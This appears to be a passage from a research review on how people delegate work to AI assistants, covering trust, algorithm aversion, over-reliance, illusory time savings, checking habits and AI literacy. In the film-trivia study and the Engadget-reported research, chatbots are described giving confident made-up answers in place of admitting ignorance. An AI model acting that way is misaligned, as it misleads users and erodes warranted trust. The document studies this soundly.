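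In the experiment where participants had only the company's details, the ratings they made before seeing the advice became more similar to the AI's over the sessions. Their first ratings didn't converge in the same way when they also saw the company's credit score from the year before. *The Confidence Equation*, the team's Journal of Management Studies summary of the later studies, reports that participants also gave the AI's advice more weight as they gained experience, though they never deferred to it completely. Seeing last year's score made them more likely to follow the AI only when that score was close to the AI's rating. Participants who got the advice from a human instead of the AI held on to their own first estimates slightly more.

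The two early experiments did not measure trust or any other psychological state, so these results are not necessarily evidence of growing trust. Anyone who gets better at rating companies will come closer to an accurate AI, whether or not they trust it. Everyone in the experiments had the AI's advice, so there is no way to tell how much their first ratings would have changed with practice alone.

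The convergence also makes reliance harder to measure. Someone who has learned to think like the AI disagrees with it less often, so it can greatly influence her work even though few cases are included in Schemmer and colleagues' rates.

### Does trust drive delegation?

The findings above on delegation all fit the common claim that trust drives delegation, but nearly all of them are correlational, and much of the evidence is about what people say they would do.

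Even the trust people report often doesn't match how much they say they would delegate. Chiatti and colleagues had 56 engineering students watch short videos and judge an AI's answers to questions about them. After each of seven answers, the students rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4 and said what they would do with a similar video: reject the AI's help, use it but verify the output, or delegate fully. When a student's trust was one point above that student's own average, the odds of choosing a higher level of delegation were about 15 times as high. Because this compares each student with themselves, the result can't be explained by some students being keener on AI than others.

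| Trust rating | Trials | Share choosing full delegation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 175 | 2% |
| 3 | 153 | 12% |
| 4 | 64 | 42% |

In these answers, trust looks close to necessary for full delegation but far from sufficient, since most students with high trust still wanted to verify the AI's work. High trust is consistent with checking, which is still worthwhile in the cost model when the assistant is right 90% of the time. The students also became more willing to delegate during the session, with the odds rising about 22% per video, although their trust showed no similar trend. The study doesn't show whether they were learning, getting used to the AI or getting tired.

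The students rated their trust just before choosing a level of delegation, so some may have picked an answer to match. Their choice also had no effect on what happened next. Logs of real actions avoid both problems. *Delegating or Doing?* reports an experiment in which 50 undergraduates could use an AI assistant to carry out 16 small jobs on a website, such as creating posts or deleting users. Half of them had instructions to use it as much as possible. About half of the variation in how much they used the assistant came from differences between people. The researchers found no sign that the students avoided delegating riskier jobs, such as deletions, but the students had little to lose if the assistant deleted the wrong user. Some people might have delegated much more than others because they were generally more trusting, but habit or a dislike of menus might also explain the difference,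 and the study did not measure trust.

People can also rely heavily on an AI that they don't trust. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students complained of the AI's hallucinations, shallow reasoning and bad mathematics, but used it a lot because it was available and easy to ask. "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option," one said. The students trusted human experts more but relied on them less. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) cites research that identifies trust as a primary driver of delegation, but also research in which reported trust and actual reliance diverge.

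The experiment by Biswas and colleagues comes closest to testing the claim, because participants made real choices, with a performance bonus at stake, and stated their beliefs before each one. That order makes it less likely that they adjusted their beliefs to justify their choices. But the researchers measured those beliefs rather than assigning them. They did set the AI's accuracy, but at a different level for each task, so the effect of accuracy can't be separated from the effect of the task. Participants delegated least in the grammar task, where the AI was least accurate, perhaps because they doubted the AI or because people are happier to judge a sentence themselves than to plan a trip.

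A cleaner test would give everyone the same task and AI but tell randomly chosen groups different things about the AI's accuracy. Lijo's test with the financial briefs had this design, but its reviewers were AI models. For people, these studies show that belief in an AI's accuracy predicts delegation, and make it plausible that changing the belief would change the behavior. How much it would change probably depends on people's other reasons for the behavior. The student stuck at 2 AM already knows that the AI is bad at math, so another warning is unlikely to make much difference.

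## Under-trust: keeping work the AI would do well

Unlike the student stuck at 2 AM, who relied on an AI despite distrusting it, some people keep work that a machine would do better, sometimes just after watching it do better. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion and were studying it well before chat assistants existed.

### Turning away from a model after seeing it err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with more than 2,300 participants. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They used past applicants' test scores, work experience and other details to predict each student's percentile rank among classmates. The ranks were based on grades, other students' respect and early career success. A statistical model also predicted these ranks from the same details.

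Some participants first completed a practice stage with 15 applicants, where they learned how far off their own predictions were, how far off the model's were, or both, depending on their group. A control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more applicants. The bonus was $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

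In *An example data analysis*, Collins counted the choices in the experiment's data. The table shows these counts next to how often participants later said that the model, and they themselves, would come within five percentiles.

| Results seen beforehand | Chose the model | Expected of the model | Expected of themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 of 91 (65%) | 47% | 37% |
| Their own | 57 of 90 (63%) | 48% | 27% |
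| The model's | 23 of 90 (26%) | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 37% | 32% |
| *Actual rate* | | *18%* | *14%* |

Seeing the model's mistakes cut the share of participants who chose it from almost two thirds to about a quarter, while seeing their own mistakes made hardly any difference. Yet the model's predictions would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. In two of the other experiments, participants ranked US states by number of airline passengers, and their errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Those who had seen the model's results were still less likely to choose it than those who had not. Across all five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better.

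Participants under-relied on the model, but they didn't exactly under-trust it. Those who had watched the model expected it to come close 28% or 37% of the time, when the true figure was 18%. They overrated both the model and themselves. In the cost model, the officer's decision depends on how p, the assistant's chance of being right, compares with h, her own. People who saw only the model's mistakes lowered p and left h too high, so betting on themselves followed from what they believed. The group that saw both sets of results is harder to explain, because on average they rated the model slightly above themselves, yet more than three quarters bet on themselves. When Dietvorst and colleagues pooled the experiments, they found that most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

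The fall from 47% to 28% took people only about two thirds of the way to the truth, so it need not contradict the finding by Biswas and colleagues that people revise their beliefs too little. Participants had started by expecting far too much. In one of the airline experiments, people who had seen no results expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed six.

People seem to have been unfairly harsh on the model's mistakes compared with human ones. In most of the experiments, seeing the model err lowered confidence in it, while seeing a human make larger errors usually left confidence in the human unchanged. Participants said that humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. That would be a good reason to forgive a human's errors, but nobody got feedback during the paid rounds, so nobody had a chance to improve.

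Self-confidence also affected whether people used the model. When Dietvorst and colleagues set an easier target, paying for any prediction within 20 percentiles of the actual result, people became more confident in themselves but no more confident in the model, and fewer chose it.

The problem also occurs outside laboratories. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) cites a survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting. Those that did made fewer forecasting errors, though this may be because better-run firms are more likely to use algorithms. One proposed remedy is to let people edit the forecasts.

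### When people prefer the algorithm

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported what looks like the opposite result. Participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise their estimate. Everyone in an experiment got the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured the weight on advice, which is how far a person moves their estimate toward the advice, divided by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 150 pounds, reads advice of 163 and settles on 156.5 has a weight on advice of 0.5.

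| Task | Participants | Weight on "algorithm" advice | Weight on "human" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predicting a song's place in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting how someone would rate a possible date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

People gave more weight to the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers, mostly specialists in judgment and decision making, to predict the result of the dating experiment, and the researchers expected the opposite.

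But people can prefer an algorithm to another person and still use it too little. In a further experiment, participants knew that the algorithm drew on 314 people's estimates. Logg and colleagues argue that participants should have replaced their own guess with the algorithm's, giving it a weight of 1, but on average they gave it a weight of 0.34.

The two sets of experiments are fairly consistent. Logg's participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake, so they resembled Dietvorst's control group, most of whom chose the model. Logg and colleagues also repeated the airline task without showing anyone any results, and 66% of participants chose the algorithm over their own estimates, whereas the original control group in that task had been closer to evenly split. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, so some apparent aversion to algorithms comes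 from people's high opinion of their own judgment.

The type of task also matters. Logg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, movies and jokes to a computer's, and other researchers have found that people rely less on algorithms for tasks they consider subjective. The dating experiment seems to be an exception, but it asked participants how a stranger would rate a date, a question with a right answer they didn't know. People may be less willing to rely on a computer to predict what they themselves will find funny.

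Experts gave advice less weight than amateurs did in a study by Logg and colleagues, who gave the same forecasting questions to 70 US national security professionals and 301 people recruited online. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the amateurs'.

A person who uses a chat assistant for work has usually seen it make mistakes, like the people who saw the model err in the 2015 experiments. That model stayed the same throughout, but companies replace the one behind a chat assistant every few months. An officer who gave up on the assistant last year because it got a total wrong may now be avoiding a mistake it no longer makes. She won't find out by doing the sums herself, because she doesn't see how the assistant would have done them. Someone who relies on it too much at least has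 a chance of coming across its errors.

### Experts with AI teammates

In trivia tournaments organized by Gor and colleagues, players could see their AI agents make mistakes during the game. Nine teams, made up of 23 experienced players, played 24 games with 16 agents. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken. Each team picked two agents at a time. At first the players knew the agents only by nicknames such as Magicarp, so they had to base their trust on results.

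Half of the game tested delegation. A moderator read out a question whose clues went from hard to easy, and any human or AI could interrupt with an answer. A correct answer won ten points. A wrong one could lose five, and it barred the whole team from answering that question again. The agents answered without asking permission, and the team's only control was to mute an agent for the rest of the game. After a clue about a large-headed man in a multicolored top hat, one agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The answer was Christ, and the agent's team had it muted immediately.

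Gor and colleagues used 387 delegation decisions to estimate how many points each team gained by muting its agents, and how many it could have gained had it known every question and answer in advance. Eight of the nine teams did better than if they had left their agents on, and these eight achieved 79% of the best possible gain. Yet only 9% of the muting decisions came at the best moment. In 73% of cases the team waited too long, which is over-reliance, and in 18% it muted too soon, which is under-reliance. Late decisions usually lost few points, which presumably explains how the teams did so well despite poor timing. The early decisions came almost ten questions too soon on average in a 20-question game. The ninth team, a strong one, muted its agents too readily and lost the points the agents would have won.

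A muted agent still gave its answers in the other half of the game, so a team that distrusted its timing could still use its knowledge. This half tested whether players adopted the agents' answers. In 1,440 decisions, players could revise their own answer after seeing their two agents' answers. The players' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%.

The low error rates given earlier, 3.9% for under-reliance and 1.7% for over-reliance, mean that teams missed the AI's answer in 39 of 998 cases and abandoned a correct answer in about 11 of 666. Teams that were confident in their first answer accounted for about 30 of the 39 misses but only 178 of the 998 cases. Expertise probably contributed to this, since players who know the subject have more reason to feel sure.

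Of the 39 misses, 20 came from just 31 cases in which one agent repeated the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one. Those 20 misses in 31 cases are the 64.5% under-reliance rate given earlier. Gor and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence that supports what one already thinks.

Judged by outcome, these teams under-relied on the AI, but their strategy was more sensible than that rate suggests. The paper's counts imply at least 183 cases in which the team and one agent were right and the other agent was wrong. When only one agent agreed with the team, keeping the team's answer was therefore correct about six times as often as switching to the other agent's. The teams also did better than they would have by never switching. They switched in 11 of the 31 cases where they should have, and gave up a correct answer that an agent supported in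 only about 3 of 604.

To do better, a team had to know which agent to believe, and the agents' confidence scores were little help. One question asked for the element halfway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One agent said carbon, with 93% confidence, and Magicarp said nitrogen, which is correct, with 87%. Different people had built the agents, and each agent calculated its scores differently, so an answer scored 93% by one agent could be less likely to be right than an answer scored 87% by another. When the team and an AI disagreed, the scores were hardly better than chance at showing who was right. Teams relied on them for only about 2% of the answers they revised. The scores therefore contributed to under-reliance mainly by being uninformative. Better scores could have shown a team that was wrong when to believe the agent that disagreed with it.

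The players had to learn this from experience. When the agents disagreed, the rate at which teams picked the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the rounds.

### Good reasons to keep a task

People can have reasons to keep a task other than under-trusting the AI. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) treat a preference for human judgment as an apparent mistake when algorithms generally do better, but not when humans do. When nobody knows which is better, the preference may or may not be a mistake. Even where the algorithm is better on average, there may be a good reason to want a human in a particular case. They also list motives unrelated to accuracy, such as wanting to be in charge, as when people plan their own vacations or find their way without GPS.

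People may also choose human forecasts because they are willing to take risks. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes later research by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, in which people accepted a greater chance of very bad human forecasts in exchange for a greater chance of very good ones. This can't fully explain the 2015 results, because participants in the larger airline experiment expected the model to get more states exactly right than they would.

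The 2026 survey of 45 everyday uses, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, used five-point scales to measure trust in the AI and a concern unrelated to accuracy, the worry that life would become less fulfilling. On a scale from 0 (the AI should do none of the task) to 4 (all of it), answers averaged 2.40 for travel and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support, where 32% of answers were 0. Each extra point of trust went with 0.47 points more automation, and each extra point of worry with 0.08 points less.

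Distrust therefore seems to explain more of people's reluctance than attachment to the task does, at least on average. But the survey didn't measure how well an AI would do any of these tasks, so it can't show whether the distrust was justified. People may, for example, have been right to trust AI least with mental health and emotional support.

About a quarter of the written answers asked the AI both to carry out the task and to help or work alongside the person. The researchers call this kind of preference bounded autonomy, in which the AI does much of the work and the person keeps the important decisions. One participant wanted an AI to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". People may want this control even when they trust the AI's competence, because it could find every free slot correctly and still not know which days they would rather avoid.

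A study of paid work found a similar reluctance. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* reports that Shao and colleagues audited 844 tasks in 104 US occupations and found that workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI agents. For nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human control than experts considered technically necessary. The experts were judging how much control the technology required, while the workers were saying how much they wanted, so the gap isn't necessarily under-trust. A worker could agree with the experts about the technology and still want to keep a task because she enjoys it or has to answer for the result. It is similarly unclear whether users under-trust an agent when they give it less autonomy than it can handle.

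### Telling the two apart

Under-trust is a false belief, so the most direct test is to compare the belief with the facts. The finance officer could take the twelve claims she filed last year, guess how many the assistant would get right, and then have it redo them. She under-trusts it if she guesses six and it gets eleven right, but if she guesses eleven and still wants to do the claims herself, she has some other reason. Twelve claims are too few to show that she can safely stop checking, but enough to reveal a large error in her estimate. She should also count the mistakes in her own versions, because the 2015 experiments suggest that people overrate themselves as well.

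It also helps to see whether she changes her mind when she learns the results. An officer who kept the claims only because she doubted the assistant should start handing them over. If she doesn't, she may have a good reason, but she may also be judging the assistant more harshly for its one wrong claim than she would judge herself. Many of Dietvorst's participants bet on themselves even after seeing both sets of results.

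She could then ask whether she would give the task to a colleague who makes as many mistakes as the assistant. If she would gladly give that colleague the claims but still write the letter to the bereaved donor herself, she is keeping the letter because of the kind of task it is, and she objects to giving the assistant the claims because it is a machine. That objection can still be reasonable, for example if the ledger is confidential or the funder wants a named person to be responsible.

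Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments come close to this comparison. Participants made their own predictions even if they had bet on the model, so choosing it didn't stop them from doing the task. In one experiment they chose between the model and another participant, so a wish to see their own judgment count couldn't affect the choice. Those who had seen the model's mistakes were still less likely to choose it. Neither enjoyment of the task nor a desire for control explains that result.

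When people do enjoy a task, the cost model can estimate how much extra time they spend by keeping it. If the assistant is right 80% of the time, doing a claim alone takes 33.5 minutes longer on average than delegating and checking it. If the officer knows this and thinks the satisfaction is worth an extra half hour a month, she isn't making a mistake about the AI.

Surveys could collect some of this information fairly easily. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* gave people who wanted little or no automation a list of possible reasons, including the consequences of a mistake, the need for empathy and "I enjoy doing this task myself". The paper doesn't report how often they chose each one. Researchers would still need to check such answers against how well the AI does the task, since a person who fears a serious mistake may be right about how likely it is.

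## Over-trust: handing over too much and checking too little

An officer who thinks too highly of her assistant can make three mistakes. She may overestimate p, the assistant's chance of being right, and hand over a task it does badly. She may accept a wrong output because she doesn't check it, or checks it and misses the error. Or, even if the assistant gets everything right, she may overestimate the time it saves because she underestimates how long prompting and checking take.

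It is still easy to hand over too much, even to the newest models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. A high general score is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can do a particular job. People can also be slow to take work back from an AI that is doing it badly. The trivia teams, for example, usually muted their agents too late.

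In the cost model, AI work below an employee's standard can still be worth having if the user checks it. Delegating a task that the AI does badly is therefore most harmful when the user also accepts the result without checking it.

### Accepting a wrong answer

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people in five experiments the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could also consult an AI. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online so that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, would tend to make up an answer, and it was wrong almost every time.

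In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the second experiment used recorded wrong answers instead. In that experiment, the figures were 44% without AI and 3% with it.

The other three experiments also measured accuracy. When no money was at stake, participants without AI got 27.5% of the questions right, and those with AI got 9.2%. One experiment asked people how confident they were in their answers, from 0 to 100. Average confidence was 30 without AI and 76 with it.

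Some participants in these three experiments gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, while declining to answer cost nothing. In the fourth experiment, a reminder of this rule appeared with every question. The "wrong" column below is the remainder after subtracting the other two.

| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
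| AI, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Paying participants for accuracy helped those with AI somewhat. They asked for its advice on 4.5 questions instead of 5.3, declined more questions and got more answers right. But at these rates, an average participant with AI would lose 36 cents over the six questions, while someone without it would lose 3 cents and someone who declined every question would lose nothing.

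In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it now often does in search engines. The results were similar. With money at stake, people declined to answer 39% of questions without AI and 7% with it, so the effect doesn't depend on people choosing to ask the AI.

### What always-wrong advice can show

Because the advice was nearly always wrong, the AI can't have reduced the number of "I don't know" answers by giving people knowledge they lacked. People without AI got about three times as many answers right, so many of those with AI must also have given up an answer they knew or could have worked out.

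The experiments can't show how often people accept wrong answers in ordinary use, or whether AI makes them less accurate overall. An assistant that was usually right would have raised the same trusting participants' scores. Marcoccia and colleagues tried their questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest one, about the vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but they were often right on the others. Nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers become equally rare when the advice is usually correct.

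Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on such bad advice can't be sensible delegation. But participants presumably didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong. Someone whose chatbot usually gets film trivia right has some reason to believe it, so relying on it may have been reasonable even though the outcome was bad. Under the payment rule, answering pays when the chance of being right is above 50%, and paid participants with AI rated their confidence at 74 out of 100 on average. If that rating is roughly a probability, their mistake was believing the advice, not deciding to answer given that belief.

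People in the film experiments deferred to AI far more than those in Logg and colleagues' experiments, who moved less than halfway toward an algorithm's advice. This may be partly because Logg's participants had to make their own estimate first, whereas those in the film experiments could see the AI's answer before settling on their own. People who use a chat assistant also usually ask it before forming an answer themselves. Most studies of reliance require participants to answer on their own first, so they may underestimate how readily people accept wrong answers in everyday use.

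### Overestimating the time saved

In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that take under five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling error or writing a thank-you message. Their three experiments had 2,691 participants. In one, 600 people predicted how long tasks would take with and without a chatbot running GPT-4o, and 1,001 people did the tasks either with it or without it. Some of the 1,001 had also made predictions.

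| | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Working with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted their own speed well but expected the AI to be about twice as fast as it was. The 7.5 seconds saved by using AI may be due to chance. On the easier version of each task, people with AI took 10 seconds longer than people without it. Just writing the prompt took 49 seconds on average, so a faster model would not have helped much.

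People also used AI more than they expected to. In another experiment, one group said they would use it for 33% of the tasks, but a second group, who could choose freely, used it for 47%. For some of the simplest tasks, including the sum, hardly anyone said they would use AI, yet between 21% and 54% did.

These participants had little reason to hurry, and some tried the chatbot out of curiosity. The tasks were also so short that writing a prompt could easily take longer than the time it saved. But the finance officer would need half an hour to do the claim herself, so delegating it is still much faster even if prompting and checking take 10 minutes instead of the 5 she expects.

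People can also misjudge how much time AI saves on longer work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. In early 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The tasks took two hours on average, and METR randomly assigned whether the programmers could use AI for each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

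Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts also expected a reduction, with economists predicting 39% and machine learning experts 38%.

The slowdown appears to be over. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 programmers. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the newcomers took 4% less. Neither result was statistically significant, but METR thinks both probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part, so the trial missed the work where people expected AI to help most. This argument assumes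 that programmers' expectations were at least roughly right, which they weren't in the first trial. Still, programmers are unlikely to have been wrong about every task they held back.

The evidence is stronger that newer models save time compared with older ones. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people tried to speed up a program for training a model. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Everyone had AI, so the pilot doesn't show how much time either model saves compared with working without it.

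Self-reports are much more optimistic. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in the spring of 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Asked in several ways how much more valuable their work had become, they gave median answers of only 1.4 to 2 times. The difference may be partly because AI makes it quick to do things that weren't worth doing before. A researcher who gets an interactive dashboard in ten minutes may count the two days it would have taken by hand as time saved, although she would never have spent two days on it. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

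People can't easily correct such an estimate from experience, because they do each task only once, with or without AI, and never see how long the other way would have taken. They may also miss some of the drawbacks. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data that the software company Faros collected from 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted, but code review time and the number of bugs per developer grew several times faster than those gains. The data don't come from an experiment, so AI may not have caused all of the increase.

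### Confidence and checking at work

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft (2025) collected 936 real examples of generative AI use at work from 319 people who used it there at least once a week. The workers said they had thought critically in 59% of the examples. In practice, this mostly meant making sure the output was good enough, for instance by comparing it with another source.

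Workers who were more confident in the AI's ability to do the task were less likely to report thinking critically. The odds were about half as high for each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale. They were about 30% higher for each extra point of confidence in doing the task alone, and about 36% higher for each extra point of confidence in judging the AI's output. General trust in AI made no difference once the analysis included confidence in the AI at the particular task. The officer's opinion of the assistant's explanations is therefore a better guide to whether she will check her heating paragraph than her opinion of AI in general.

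Checking less isn't necessarily a sign of over-trust, since someone whose assistant is nearly always right at a task should check it less, and the survey did not measure whether the outputs were right. It also relied on people's own accounts of their thinking, and a worker who overlooked a problem may not realize that she should have thought harder. The results show that confidence and checking are related, but not that too much confidence causes people to miss errors.

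### Why people check too little

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent, decisive answer makes people feel they know enough to respond. This is plausible, but none of their experiments compared a fluent answer with a clumsy one, so people might have accepted a badly worded answer just as readily. The researchers acknowledge that participants may simply have trusted the AI, or felt that having an answer available made it easier to commit to one.

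There is better evidence for **effort saving**. Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to work with or without AI. Those with AI reported less mental effort (1.74 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.36) but saved hardly any time. Effort may also explain why people asked the AI less often when they were paid for accuracy, if the money made it worthwhile to think for themselves. But saving effort can't easily explain why "I don't know" almost disappeared in the film experiments, because leaving a box blank is less work than asking an AI and typing in its answer.

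In the survey, 44 of the 319 workers mentioned lack of time as a reason for not thinking critically. One, who worked in sales, wrote, "I must reach a certain quota daily or risk losing my job." But people also over-rely on AI when they aren't in a hurry. Marcoccia and colleagues cite experiments by Shaw and Nave in which people who consulted an AI that was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither time pressure nor payment eliminated this pattern. Extra time won't help people who see no reason to check, though it may help the salesperson.

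The remaining explanation is habit, formed over a long run of correct outputs. Research on older automation found that people scrutinize a machine less as they come to trust it more. Some of the survey's answers fit this explanation. Trust and reliance on AI was the most common reason for not thinking critically, given by 83 people, and some said the AI had already proved itself on similar tasks. One worker who had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional was sure it could do such a simple task and "just never thought about it."

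Experiments with chat assistants offer only indirect support for this explanation. Yu and colleagues had some people do two tasks with AI and others do two alone, then let everyone choose whether to use AI for two easy ones. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5% of the easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, although it was. So using AI can quickly lead to more use, but two tasks are not a long run, and the researchers say that inertia could explain the result. A direct test would vary how many correct answers people see before the first wrong one, and measure how many people notice the error.

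A claims officer may skip a check because she is tired, because she has a deadline or because the last fifty claims were fine. These causes need different remedies. A warning that AI makes mistakes might help in the last case, but it won't give her more energy or time.

People also skip checks for reasons other than over-trust. In the survey, 58 people said they had difficulty inspecting the AI's answers, for example because they didn't know the subject well enough. Another 11 said critical thinking wasn't part of their job, including someone who wrote marketing campaigns and left verification to colleagues. That arrangement is sensible if the colleagues know that nobody has checked the text before them.

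### Why better models' errors are harder to catch

A better model makes fewer errors, but those that remain may be harder to notice. For example, a user who tested one of the newer models on the easier film questions might well have found it reliable and then had little reason to doubt its wrong answer about the vehicle.

Better models may also answer questions that weaker ones would have declined. Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers* describes 2024 research by José Hernández-Orallo and others. They found that more advanced chatbots were more accurate but also more likely to give a wrong answer instead of saying "I don't know", and that people were too quick to believe the wrong answers. When an assistant declines a question, the user knows to look elsewhere. Those chatbots are now old, and neither finding shows how many errors people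 catch in the work of the best current models.

The cost model shows what would happen if the obvious errors disappeared first. Suppose the charity's assistant gets 20 claims in 100 wrong. Twelve errors are obvious, such as a missing total, and the officer catches them all when she checks. The other eight are subtle, such as a grant in the wrong year, and she catches three. A new version makes only four errors in 100 claims, all subtle, and she is no better at catching subtle errors than before.

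| Per 100 claims | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 20 | 4 |
| Caught if she checks | 15 | 1.5 |
| Detection rate | 75% | 37.5% |
| Sent out wrong if she checks | 5 | 2.5 |
| Sent out wrong if she doesn't check | 20 | 4 |

The new version makes 80% fewer errors, but if the officer keeps checking, the number she misses falls by only half. She also has less reason to check. With the invented figures used earlier, a claim takes an average of nearly 18 minutes if she checks it and 14 if she sends it unread, so she should stop checking. If she does, four wrong claims in 100 reach the funder, only one fewer than when she was checking the old version's work.

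She still benefits from the new version, because each claim used to take 26.5 minutes on average. But her decision to stop checking depends on how much harm a wrong claim does. If a wrong claim took more than about nine hours to fix, rather than five, she should keep checking, even though she would find only one or two errors in every hundred claims.

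## AI literacy: what it changes and what it does not

An officer who knew which mistakes the new version still makes could check only for those. Such knowledge is part of AI literacy, but a course or test may leave it out and instead cover how to write prompts or recognize AI in a product. Perhaps only some kinds of AI literacy change how people divide work with an assistant, so it matters which kind researchers measure when they compare people's AI literacy.

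### Ratings, tests and behavior

The easiest way to measure AI literacy is to have people rate themselves. *MAILS* (2023) presents a questionnaire, tested on 300 German-speaking adults, with separate scores for using AI, understanding it, detecting it and knowing about its ethics. It also scores people's ability to create AI and their confidence that they can learn and solve problems with it.

*Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) introduces AICOS, a knowledge test with right and wrong answers, and researchers at Monash University in Australia built another, GLAT, for generative AI. University students overestimate their ability to work with these systems, according to The Debrief's *Think Your Student Can Pass an AI Literacy Test?*, a news report on the Monash research.

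Researchers can also watch what people do, such as whether they rewrite a poor prompt or question a doubtful answer.

These methods can give different results. A self-rating partly measures confidence, and people who know little about AI may not realize how much they don't know. A test measures knowledge of facts, but someone who knows that models invent sources may still not open the ones a model cites. Behavior depends on time and motivation as well as knowledge. The finance officer might rate herself poorly and fail a question about training data, yet compare every total with the ledger because that is how she has always worked.

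In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), 116 French pupils aged about 13 to 15 solved six science problems with a chatbot. The pupils' answers to a questionnaire about generative AI had practically no correlation with their results (0.01) and did not predict how they handled the chatbot. But the questionnaire covered attitudes and trust as well as knowledge, and nobody had validated it for this age group, so a better one might predict more.

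### Willingness to use AI

In seven studies, Tully, Longoni and Appel found that people who know less about AI tend to want to use it more (*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, 2025). Between 64% and 74% of respondents in four polls they ran predicted the reverse, and all 36 executives they questioned at a European insurance company would have aimed AI products at the better-informed customers.

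In a study of 27 countries, about 6 percentage points fewer people agreed with favorable statements about AI products where the country's AI skills score was twice as high. But the score is based on indicators such as AI job titles and programming activity, so it mostly describes specialists. The link also weakened by about 40% when the researchers accounted for each country's level of development.

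In the other six studies, individuals took a knowledge test with 17 or 25 questions. The table expresses each result as the change associated with scoring one standard deviation higher on the test, roughly the gap between an average scorer and someone who scores higher than five in six people.

| Participants | What they reported | Scale | Change with higher literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | How much of a writing assignment they would leave to AI | 1–5 | −0.2 |
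| 401 online workers | How often they had used five kinds of AI tool in six months | 1–5 | −0.2 |
| 1,006 people representative of the US | Preference for AI over a human in five tasks, such as making up a funny story | 1–7 | −0.5 |
| 1,000 online participants | General openness to AI products | 1–7 | −0.1 |
| 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human in 26 tasks | 1–7 | −0.2 |
| 1,006 consumers, in two groups | The same preference, for tasks that seem to need human qualities | 1–7 | −0.4 |
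| | The same preference, for tasks that do not | 1–7 | +0.2 |

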